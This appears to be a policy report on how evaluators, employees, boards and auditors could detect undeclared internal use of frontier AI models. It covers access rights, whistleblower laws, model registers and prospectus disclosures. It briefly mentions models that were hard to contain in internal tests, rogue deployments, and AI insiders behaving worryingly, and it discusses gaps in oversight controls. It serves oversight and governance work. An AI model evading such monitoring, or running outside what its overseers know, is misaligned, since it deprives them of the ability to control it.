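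Charnock and colleagues set out the choices that companies and evaluators still have to make. An assessment can last for a fixed or flexible period, or run continuously. It can happen when the company likes, at regular intervals, after an incident or without warning. The evaluators might publish anything from nothing at all to a detailed report, and might take serious concerns to a senior employee, the board or a government body. For most of these choices, older industries offer a comparison:

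| | Charnock and colleagues' proposal | US bank examiners | US resident nuclear inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | Continuous | Regular examinations; permanent teams at the largest banks | Permanent post at each operating plant |
| **Timing** | Ongoing, plus investigations after serious incidents | The regulator decides | The inspector decides, and may arrive unannounced |
| **Publication** | Detailed report at least every quarter | Examination reports are confidential; formal enforcement orders are usually public | Regular public reports, without sensitive security details |
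| **Escalation** | Senior employee, then the board; government if those fail | The bank's board, then the regulator's own powers | The regulator, which can impose fines or order a shutdown |

Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors have legal powers that METR lacks. Title 12, section 481 of the US Code lets examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Federal regulations (10 CFR 50.70) require a nuclear plant to give resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access" equivalent to that of regular employees. Staff may not tell their colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

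Both regulators get most of their money from fees on the industries they inspect, so they differ from METR in who controls the inspection, not in being free of industry money. A bank that dislikes its examiner cannot hire another one or end the visit, whereas an AI company can do both with its evaluator, at least until a law or binding contract prevents it.

Bank examiners see almost everything inside a bank, but they report to the regulator and publish almost nothing, because a bad report could start a run. Nuclear inspectors publish much more, which suggests that regular public reporting can coexist with tight security. Charnock and colleagues' plan is closer to the nuclear model. The company could redact sensitive information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable, and the evaluator would state whether any redaction affected the conclusions.

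Their proposal for continuous assessment seems right, because a model can go from first internal use to public announcement in six weeks. It would be expensive, though, and evaluators who spend years in the same office may come to see the company's problems the way its staff do.

### Could an evaluator find a model that nobody mentioned?

An evaluator who can only request specific documents has the same circular problem as a regulator, because they must know a model exists before they can ask for its test results. Testing the models a company supplies doesn't solve this, because the company could present its second-best model as its best, and the evaluator could measure that model perfectly without suspecting that a better one existed.

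So far, companies have usually told evaluators about unreleased models themselves. On 14 August, two days after METR's assessment began, Anthropic revealed an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic had already decided to count this model and disclosed it voluntarily, so the disclosure is little evidence of whether METR could have found a model that the company had left out.

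Before 1991, international nuclear inspectors visited Iraq regularly, but they mainly checked the nuclear material it had declared. After the Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been inspecting. The International Atomic Energy Agency later sought wider rights to visit undeclared places. AI evaluators face a similar risk, because an undeclared model would most likely run in the same data centres as the declared ones.

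An evaluator could get around part of the problem by requesting records that can be found without knowing a model's name, such as every set of weights that the company's servers loaded in the past 90 days, or every job that held more than 1,000 chips for a day. It should draw these lists directly from the systems, because a manager's spreadsheet would repeat the manager's omissions. Charnock and colleagues propose that the company grant any request unless it has a specific reason not to, and explain each refusal. If the company refuses to provide a complete list, the evaluator should report the refusal, since it could be informative.

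Employee-like access also helps informally, because an evaluator who can read internal chat channels and talk to engineers would soon hear about a model that most of the staff use. At Anthropic in February 2026, such an evaluator would probably have heard of Mythos Preview within days, about a month before the public did.

A model known to only twelve people would be much harder to find. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. If a company's leaders kept a project from those employees, the evaluators wouldn't see it either. Employee-like access by itself also wouldn't reveal a rogue deployment, since by definition the employees don't know about it.

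Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR later acknowledged that its practices at the time would not have been robust to a developer trying to game the review. Access has improved a great deal since then, but in autumn 2026 Anthropic could still turn down requests. An embedded evaluator would probably find undeclared use that is widespread or forgotten. Finding use that somebody had deliberately restricted would take complete system records, unannounced visits and some luck.

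### Checking Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several voluntary limits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make models more capable.

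Anyone can check whether Anthropic releases a model. The training delay is harder to confirm, but a large pretraining run occupies so many chips for so long that an evaluator with access to the job records should notice it. Smaller research continues during the delay, so the evaluator would need to know how Anthropic distinguishes it from the training it delays. The 14-day wait is much harder to verify because it restricts what staff do with a model they may be allowed to run for other purposes, such as safety testing.

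Anthropic would have to define the wait precisely before anyone could verify it. Staff used a series of early versions of Mythos Preview before the final one existed. If the 14 days start with the first usable version, they may be over before training ends. If they restart with every version, researchers might hardly ever get to use the model. Anthropic would also have to define what counts as "capabilities research". An engineer who asks a new model to repair a crashed training job could call that maintenance, and a safety researcher may discover a technique that makes the next model more capable.

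With those definitions settled, an evaluator would need several kinds of evidence:

- **A complete, dated list of versions**, checked against stored weights and server records, to establish when each wait began and whether any model is missing.
- **Permission records** for the 14 days, showing which people and agents could reach the model.
- **Usage logs** with enough of each request to judge what it was for.
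- **Records of code and experiments** that identify the exact model version behind each piece of work.
- **Private interviews** with researchers who would have wanted to use the model early.

Technical blocks would be more convincing than reading logs afterwards. Suppose staff and agents send a new model two million requests during the wait, and 200 of them are for capabilities research. A random sample of 300 requests would have only a 3% chance of including one of them. For a 95% chance, the evaluator would have to read about 30,000 requests. If Anthropic instead blocked the accounts of every capabilities team for 14 days, the evaluator could test the block and then concentrate on the few accounts that still had access. Someone could still do forbidden research from a safety account, but the evaluator could find it much more easily.

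The date METR used for unreleased models would help less than it might seem. Suppose a model became usable on 1 March and most employees got it on 15 March. Those dates would fit the promise whether or not ten researchers had been using the model to design experiments since 2 March.

METR's experience also raises a doubt about access. Midway through the autumn assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. Bot Mutiny gives no reason for the decision, and there may have been a good one. But confirming the 14-day wait would require a similar distinction for individual requests instead of whole budgets.

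Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" such commitments is premature. Companies rarely make structured claims that an evaluator could prove or disprove, and nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI. This makes it very hard to verify a claim that a model is safe. The 14-day promise is easier to verify because it concerns dates and uses, so an evaluator could confirm that Anthropic waited without deciding whether the wait made anyone safer.

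Any wait that began after the announcement would have ended on 14 December at the earliest, and METR finished its assessment a month before the promise was made. The six METR staff with employee-like access could carry out the first real check of that promise. A useful public report would give the model's start and end dates, the number of accounts with access, the share of requests the evaluators examined, and any records Anthropic declined to show them.

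## Can employees bring undeclared use to light?

An evaluator could miss a model that a small team kept out of the company's records, but the team would know about it. OpenAI's staff, for example, saw the first warning signs about eight weeks before the public heard who had attacked Hugging Face. While a model stays internal, its developer's staff may be the only people who know it exists.

California's internal-use summaries are confidential, so an engineer who works with a model every day usually can't tell whether the company has described that use to the state. The officials who read the summaries know what the company declared but not what it left out. An employee's report is valuable because it lets officials compare the company's summary with what the employee has seen.

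### An engineer finds an unreported model

Suppose that in May 2027 an engineer at the invented company Quillfen AI is tracing a fault in the software that assigns jobs to chips. She finds a set of weights she doesn't recognise, which twelve colleagues are using to generate training data. Quillfen promises in its published framework to assess the risks of every model in internal use, but she can't find an assessment for this one. She works in San Francisco, and Quillfen is large enough for all of SB 53 to apply.

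An employee's protection depends first on her job. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects a "covered employee", defined as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk ...". Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities clearly qualifies. An engineer who keeps a computing cluster running may not, unless her duties include something like protecting weights from theft. The definition doesn't mention contractors. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group the law protects.

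A covered employee may report that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. She needs only reasonable cause to believe this. She may tell the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The company may not punish her for reporting or enforce a contract that forbids it.

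That list does not include journalists, outside evaluators or the Office of Emergency Services, although the Office receives the internal-use summaries and could check whether this model appears in them. California's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, partly fills this gap by protecting any employee who reports a violation of law to a government agency.

The engineer's best ground for a protected report is the missing assessment, because a large developer that fails to follow its own framework violates SB 53. The model's existence is not enough, since using an unannounced model breaks no law and does not by itself show a catastrophic danger. If Quillfen had promised less in its framework, the engineer might have had nothing to report, so a company's own promises help determine what its employees can safely disclose.

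SB 53's whistleblower rules cover more models than the rest of the law. They define catastrophic risk in terms of foundation models generally, not only those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A covered employee could therefore report a danger from a smaller internal model that the company has no duty to mention in any filing.

If the engineer is not a covered employee, she can still rely on section 1102.5 to report the missing assessment. But she would lose protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law, and she would have no right to use the anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires large developers to provide. The company must send anyone who reports through this channel a monthly update on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any the report accuses. Quillfen's board could therefore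 hear about the model within three months even if management had never mentioned it. But only twelve people use the model, so anyone reading the report might identify the engineer by remembering who had been repairing the scheduling software.

The Attorney General may pass a covered employee's report to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering risks to trade secrets and security. SB 53 sets no deadline for acting on the report and doesn't require anyone to tell the employee what happened. The report is exempt from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must produce an annual summary of these reports, containing only anonymous, aggregated information. The summary covers reports that covered employees made under the new rules and that the Attorney General has reviewed, so this engineer's might not be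 counted.

If Quillfen fired a covered employee, she would have to show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. A court could grant temporary relief while the case continued, and award legal fees if she won. These are strong protections, but she would have to bring the case herself, because SB 53's civil penalties don't cover retaliation.

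### New York, Illinois and the EU

Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that legislators removed a section of the original RAISE Act that protected employees, contractors and subcontractors. Section 740 of the state's general labour law still protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who report either a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The danger does not have to threaten 50 people, so someone worried about a lawful internal model may be better protected in New York than in California, even though New York has no whistleblower rules for AI. However, employees must usually try to alert their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions such as when they reasonably expect the employer to destroy evidence.

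Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal process, with monthly updates and quarterly summaries for officers and directors. California's SB 53 contains the same requirements, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes the Illinois process as going beyond California's approach. Illinois employees may also use the state Attorney General's Workplace Rights Hotline.

In the EU, employees can report directly to the regulator through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which accepts anonymous reports and supporting documents in any EU language. Through a secure inbox, the AI Office can ask follow-up questions and whistleblowers can check on progress while remaining anonymous. The Commission launched the tool in late November 2025 for people with a professional connection to a provider, including employees, contractors and shareholders, according to Pingen's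 *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026). The EU's Whistleblower Directive began protecting them from retaliation only on 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), so anyone who used the tool in its first eight months took a larger risk.

The directive also protects people who go public, but only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. It works through the laws of EU countries, which would be hard to enforce against a dismissal in San Francisco. It is also unresolved whether the AI Act covers purely internal models. If it doesn't, keeping one from the AI Office is not a breach, though a whistleblower needs only reasonable grounds to believe there was one.

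### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

No US federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025, and it went to a Senate committee. Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* shows no further action as of June 2026. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment had not yet been voted on in August, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

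The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law or a "substantial and specific" danger. They could report to a regulator or any member of Congress. An employee who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay. The company could not use a confidentiality agreement to override these rights.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but point out several gaps. The bill protects a report of danger only if the company has failed "to appropriately respond", so a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. It covers only violations of federal law, although the states wrote most of the rules on internal use. It also leaves out the staff of independent evaluators. A METR researcher who found an undeclared model while working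 inside Anthropic probably couldn't use the act against Anthropic, because the researcher's employer would be METR.

The draft Great American AI Act, a competing proposal, is narrower. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would protect employees who report violations of federal AI laws, so it would not cover reports of most lawful undeclared use. The draft would also suspend state laws on AI model development for three years.

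The main protections compare as follows:

| | Who may report | What they may report | To whom outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger; violations of SB 53 | Attorney General; federal authorities |
| **California, general law** | Any employee | Violations of law | Government agencies |
| **New York, general law** | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Public bodies |
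| **EU** | People with a professional connection to a provider | Breaches of the AI Act | AI Office; the public in limited cases |
| **Federal bill (proposed)** | Current and former employees; independent contractors | Violations of federal law; substantial and specific danger, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Attorney General, regulators, police, Congress |

### OpenAI's exit agreements and later dismissals

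In 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. After press coverage, OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the promise. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements silenced them, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

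Some of this has changed. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024, and Anthropic's safety policy of the same month promised staff a way to report violations of the policy anonymously. SB 53 now overrides contracts that would stop covered employees from making protected reports. The letter's second complaint still applies to much internal use, because California protects warnings about lawful conduct only when the danger is catastrophic.

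It is also unclear how freely employees can talk to outside evaluators. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. He said that talking to METR was his job. According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by three supporters of AI whistleblowers, Balesni said he was told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations.

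Neither side has published enough to settle why OpenAI fired them. Embedded assessments depend on staff speaking frankly, and the dispute may still discourage other employees from doing so, because they now have reason to wonder how much they can safely tell an evaluator. SB 53 would give them little help, because it doesn't protect disclosures to private evaluators. Companies that invite evaluators could fix this by promising in writing not to punish staff for answering the evaluators' questions.

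### What the Axios report established

Employees who distrust the official channels can talk to a reporter. On 24 November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told Axios that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. They said some of the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

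The report is good evidence that such models existed and that their safety was in dispute. So many sources are unlikely to have invented the same story, and the companies had already published mathematical proofs by unreleased models. Neither company denied having such models when it replied to Axios. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

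The story is much weaker evidence about how dangerous the models are. The sources are anonymous, so readers can't tell how many had used the models and how many had heard about them from colleagues. Two dozen people are also a small part of the two companies' staff, and worried employees have more reason to call a reporter. The phrase "far more powerful" isn't tied to any measurement. Mills describes what the models had done in mathematics and in tests, but not how many models there were, which ones staff used for everyday work, or how much computing power they took. A regulator could use the story to write a precise request for records, but could hardly base a penalty on it.

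If the companies keep their best models for internal use, leaks will matter more, because a later release will no longer reveal what staff had been using.

### Evidence from corporate fraud

The best-known evidence on how often employees expose wrongdoing is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), in which Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of them to light, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%). These percentages cover only frauds that somebody discovered, so they don't measure how often employees knew of a fraud and kept quiet.

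Rewards seemed to encourage employees to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered. Such rewards are common in health care, where employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in industries where these rewards were not available. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. In 82% of the cases where the employee's name was known, the employee was fired, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities changed significantly.

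The Securities and Exchange Commission has run its own programme since 2011, paying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. In the year to that month, it received almost 25,000 tips, over 14,000 of them from two people, and paid 47 whistleblowers. An AI regulator that offered rewards would need enough staff to sort through the tips.

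Rewards paid as a share of penalties would be hard to apply to undeclared use. Lawful use carries no penalty, and a violation of SB 53 carries at most $1 million. A 30% share of that would be $300,000, less than a sixth of what Kokotajlo stood to lose. A fixed payment, or a guarantee against losing equity, would probably be a stronger incentive for a senior engineer.

Securities law may already help at publicly traded companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects their employees when they report shareholder fraud, and Gitau and colleagues note that the Supreme Court extended this protection to employees of the companies' contractors. Anthropic's staff gained that protection when the company went public in November 2026. An engineer who believed Anthropic had misled investors about its internal models could report it and might qualify for a reward, but only if the error was important to investors.

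### Secrecy, equity and fewer witnesses

A company can have good security reasons to restrict a sensitive project to a few people, but each of them then knows that a leak would be easy to trace. They may also own shares that would lose value if a report seriously harmed the company, and an employee on a work visa could have to leave the country after being fired. Federal law allows people to disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. Staff with security clearances face criminal penalties if they take classified work to a reporter, and have to report concerns through separate channels.

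Automation may matter more than any of these in the long run, because agents are taking over work that used to have human witnesses. Suppose twenty engineers run a project, and each has a 3% chance of reporting a serious problem. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 46% (1 − 0.97^20). If agents take over most of the work and only four engineers remain, that chance falls to 11%. The engineers who remain are also likely to be senior, with more equity at stake, and may see only a summary of what the agents did.

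AI agents leave transcripts, which can be better evidence than an engineer's memory. But a transcript is useful only if someone reads it, and on a restricted project the only people allowed to read it may be the ones who set the agents to work. If at least one person outside each project could read its transcripts and take concerns to the board, there would again be a witness to undeclared use.

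## How could a board find out what its own company runs?

Delaware law, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI, lets directors examine company records for any purpose reasonably related to their job, so they don't have to wait for a worried employee to come to them. But directors meet only a few times a year and mostly read what managers send them. A director who has never heard of a model won't ask for its records, and managers may not mention it because they consider it routine.

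### How OpenAI's board learned of ChatGPT

Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until late 2023, told the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned about it on Twitter. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he disagreed with Toner's recollection of events. If Toner is right, managers did not necessarily mean to hide anything. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a "research preview", and they may not have expected it to matter much. But if a board isn't told about a public launch in advance, it could easily be unaware of a model that only staff use.

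Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) describes two other episodes from around that time. Altman told the board that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one. Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval, and a director heard about this from an employee in the hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Asking for the record worked in the first case because Toner knew what to ask for, but the board learned of the India test only by chance.

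In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about safety, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

### Who can ask now

OpenAI has since changed its structure. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a model's release even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. These powers appear in an October 2025 memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, but Stokel-Walker notes that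 many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board.

The memorandum lets Kolter attend the commercial board's meetings and see the information it receives about AI safety. He is therefore about as well informed as the other directors, and if managers leave a model out of their briefing, he won't hear about it either. The committee's power to halt a release has no effect on a model that OpenAI never plans to release, such as the prototype behind the Hugging Face intrusion. For such a model, the committee would have to rely on its broader power over safety procedures. Stix and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework did cover significant agents used only inside the company.

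Anthropic relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Company law lets Anthropic's directors weigh the public interest against profit but doesn't make them answerable to the public. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the trust as a remedy for this. The trust can elect and remove four of the seven directors. A company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, according to the Anthropic prospectus of November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

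Less is known about what the trustees get to see. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an online post written before the company went public, reports that Anthropic has to notify them before it takes certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trust agreement was not public at that point. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, reports that the trust can also block major decisions under undisclosed terms. According to another online post, *The Filing*, the trustees get regular safety briefings, can request outside review of the company's risk reports, and have a say in who does the review. If this is accurate, the outside review is the most useful of the three, because managers write the briefings.

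Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. They would probably need their own technical staff to understand a list of model versions.

Google and Meta have no comparable body. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose directors also oversee search, advertising and cloud computing. Alphabet's two founders control more than half of the votes. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research, but it conducts these reviews itself. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. Meta's February 2025 framework would restrict internal access to a high-risk model, and leaves such decisions to senior managers. Meta's Oversight Board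 reviews content decisions on the company's platforms and has no authority over its AI models.

### A deployment board and internal auditors

Stix and colleagues propose an independent Internal Deployment Overseeing Board specifically to oversee a company's internal use of its models. A team of employees would test each highly advanced model before staff could use it, set technical limits on access, and report to the board. The board would then decide whether the company may use the model internally, who may use it and for what. It could consist of outside experts or, for models that affect national security, government officials. It could review usage daily and audit permissions after a near miss.

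Having an outside board rule on internal use would close the gap left by powers that apply only to releases, but it could be slow. Anthropic's staff received Claude Mythos Preview after a 24-hour review, and the board would have to match that pace for every important version or accept that staff will start without its ruling. A deeper problem is that the board would rule only on models the team submits, although daily usage data might still expose the others.

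Internal auditors are better placed to look for what nobody has submitted. Many large companies organise risk management in three "lines": the teams that do the work, the specialists who set and monitor the rules, and auditors who check both. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI developers need the third line. Internal auditors are independent of senior management and report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. They could tell directors whether the company's controls work and hear concerns from whistleblowers.

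Schuett also lists the drawbacks: audits slow people down, senior managers can gain influence over the auditors, and the results depend on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. To limit managers' influence, the audit committee should hire, pay and dismiss the head of audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* also discusses whether to employ auditors or bring them in from outside, a choice that trades off independence against protecting secrets.

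### Six records for the board

A board could start with the following records, in this order:

1. A register of every model in use. Staff enter each set of weights before anyone can run it, with the date, its purpose, any safeguards removed, and a fingerprint (a short code calculated from the weights, which changes if they do).
2. An owner for each entry. One named employee confirms every quarter that the entry is still correct. If nobody will sign, the model is switched off.
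3. A log of permission changes, showing who let a person or agent do something new, such as change production code. A model can become more dangerous in this way without any change to its weights.
4. The split of computing power by model and purpose, in chip-hours, with a separate line for hours that nobody has claimed.
5. An incident log that staff fill in before they decide how serious a problem is. The committee reads the serious cases and a random sample of those that staff dismissed. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff decided that a warning did not justify stopping a test, and a second reader might have disagreed.
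6. Spot checks, in which auditors compare the register with access and billing records that they extract themselves.

For most meetings, directors would need only a one-page summary of this, listing new models, entries without an owner and records that don't match. The committee's chair should hear about an important new model within a day or two, because a period like the six weeks between Mythos Preview's first internal use and its announcement could easily fall between quarterly meetings.

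Companies may soon keep much of this information anyway. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic's safety policy includes a plan for an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company would record critical AI development activity and use AI to search for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI. Directors could ask for a register compiled from those records.

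### Finding an unregistered model at Quillfen

Suppose internal auditors at Quillfen AI, a fictional company, check the records for April 2027, a month before an engineer stumbles on the model that twelve of her colleagues are using. The register lists 46 sets of weights, but the storage system's access log shows that Quillfen's chips loaded 49. A program compares the fingerprints of the loaded weights with the register and finds three that match no entry.

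Two of the three models are compressed copies of a registered model, and their fingerprints differ because compression changes the stored numbers. Twelve accounts loaded the third on 22 days. Billing records show that it ran on 400 chips around the clock on those days, and that the team charged the 211,200 chip-hours (400 × 24 × 22) to "data preparation". At $2 an hour, they cost about $422,000. The auditors now have the names of the users, the dates and a budget code, so they can ask the team's manager why the model has no owner. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the team thinking that a temporary version didn't need an entry.

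The split of computing power would not have exposed this model, because it took only 0.03% of April's chip-hours if Quillfen has a million chips. A small random sample of jobs would probably have missed it too. Comparing every fingerprint takes little effort and is certain to find the model if the access log is complete.

The log may be incomplete. If the team had rented chips through a separate cloud account, Quillfen's storage system would have no trace of the model. Auditors could work from a list of every cloud company that Quillfen pays, but the list could miss an account that ran on free credits from a business partner, since those might not generate a bill. The register can also be too vague. A long training run saves many intermediate versions, so staff may be tempted to group them under a single entry for "experimental versions" and exempt them from fingerprinting. Someone could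 then pass off a hidden model as one of these versions.

A rogue deployment running on a registered model would pass the check, because its fingerprint would match. To find it, auditors would have to look for agent accounts without an owner and for chip-hours that nobody requested. They would also need logs that neither agents nor the managers under review can edit.

### Delaware's duty of oversight

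Directors have a legal reason to set up such a system. Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, Delaware courts have expected them to make a good-faith effort to create a reporting system for important risks and to respond to its warnings. Lawsuits under this rule usually fail because shareholders must show bad faith, not just poor judgement.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's lawsuit to proceed after three people died from eating listeria-contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. By analogy, an AI company's board would be in a weak position if it had no process for hearing about dangerous internal models, and even a poor process would be much easier to defend than none.

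The analogy is limited because courts have mostly applied the duty to violations of law, and much undeclared use is lawful. SB 53 narrows this gap by making a large developer's published framework binding, so a board that never checks could overlook a violation.

The duty may also discourage directors from asking for too much detail. If a register shows them a problem and they do nothing, shareholders can use the register as evidence against them. What directors put in writing matters even more since Delaware changed its law in 2025, because shareholders who ask to inspect a company's records now mostly get formal board materials such as minutes. Short oral briefings, which a cautious lawyer might recommend, offer poor protection after *Marchand*, where the absence of board discussion counted against the directors.

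### What Anthropic told investors in November 2026

Securities law gives directors a more personal reason to check. If a document used to sell shares to the public contains an important false statement or omission, investors can sue the directors individually. Outside directors can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably and had good reason to believe the document.

A company usually doesn't have to tell investors about an internal model, but it can't tell them that staff use only released models if that is untrue. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an omission violates the main rule against securities fraud only if it makes something the company did say misleading.

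Anthropic's prospectus shows how much such a document can reveal. Zinner compared three versions of a paragraph about the pace of the company's research. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify" a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. On 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It also deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

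The 2 November change shows what securities law can achieve. American courts have let investors sue companies that described a risk as hypothetical when it had already occurred, so companies have a reason to correct such wording even when doing so is embarrassing. The public learned that Anthropic had previously failed to notice its own acceleration in time, which is a warning to any board that relies on managers to report a change of pace.

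The 10 November announcement was less informative. Anthropic had stated in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy also counts acceleration that the company expects. Anthropic did not say in the prospectus which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The original filing devoted 90 pages to risk, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), so a reader could easily have missed one revised paragraph.

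Filings are also a poor way to find out about particular internal models. They cover what matters to investors, and a model used by twelve people could have dangerous permissions without affecting the share price until something went wrong. The prospectus did warn that, as Claude speeds up Anthropic's work, the company "may lose visibility across certain processes". A director could reasonably ask managers which processes those are and ask to see the forecasts behind the threshold decision. Anthropic had withheld forecasts about future models from the public version of METR's assessment, but it would have much less reason to keep them from its own board.

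## Who keeps count of frontier AI use inside governments?

Most US civilian agencies must publish a list of the AI they use and what it is for, which no AI company does. A presidential order created these use-case inventories in 2020, and Congress required them by law in 2022. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules. For the most recent round, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gave agencies until 22 December 2025 to file their lists and until 28 January 2026 to publish them.

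### What a US inventory contains

An agency must list any AI that it is developing, buying, piloting or using, or has retired since its last inventory. This includes AI that a contractor built or runs for the agency. Each entry has up to 32 fields. Of these, 23 can apply to any use, and include its name, the problem it should solve, its outputs, its start date, the vendor and whether it involves personal information. The other nine apply only to deployed uses that the agency considers "high-impact", and cover matters such as testing, independent review and appeals.

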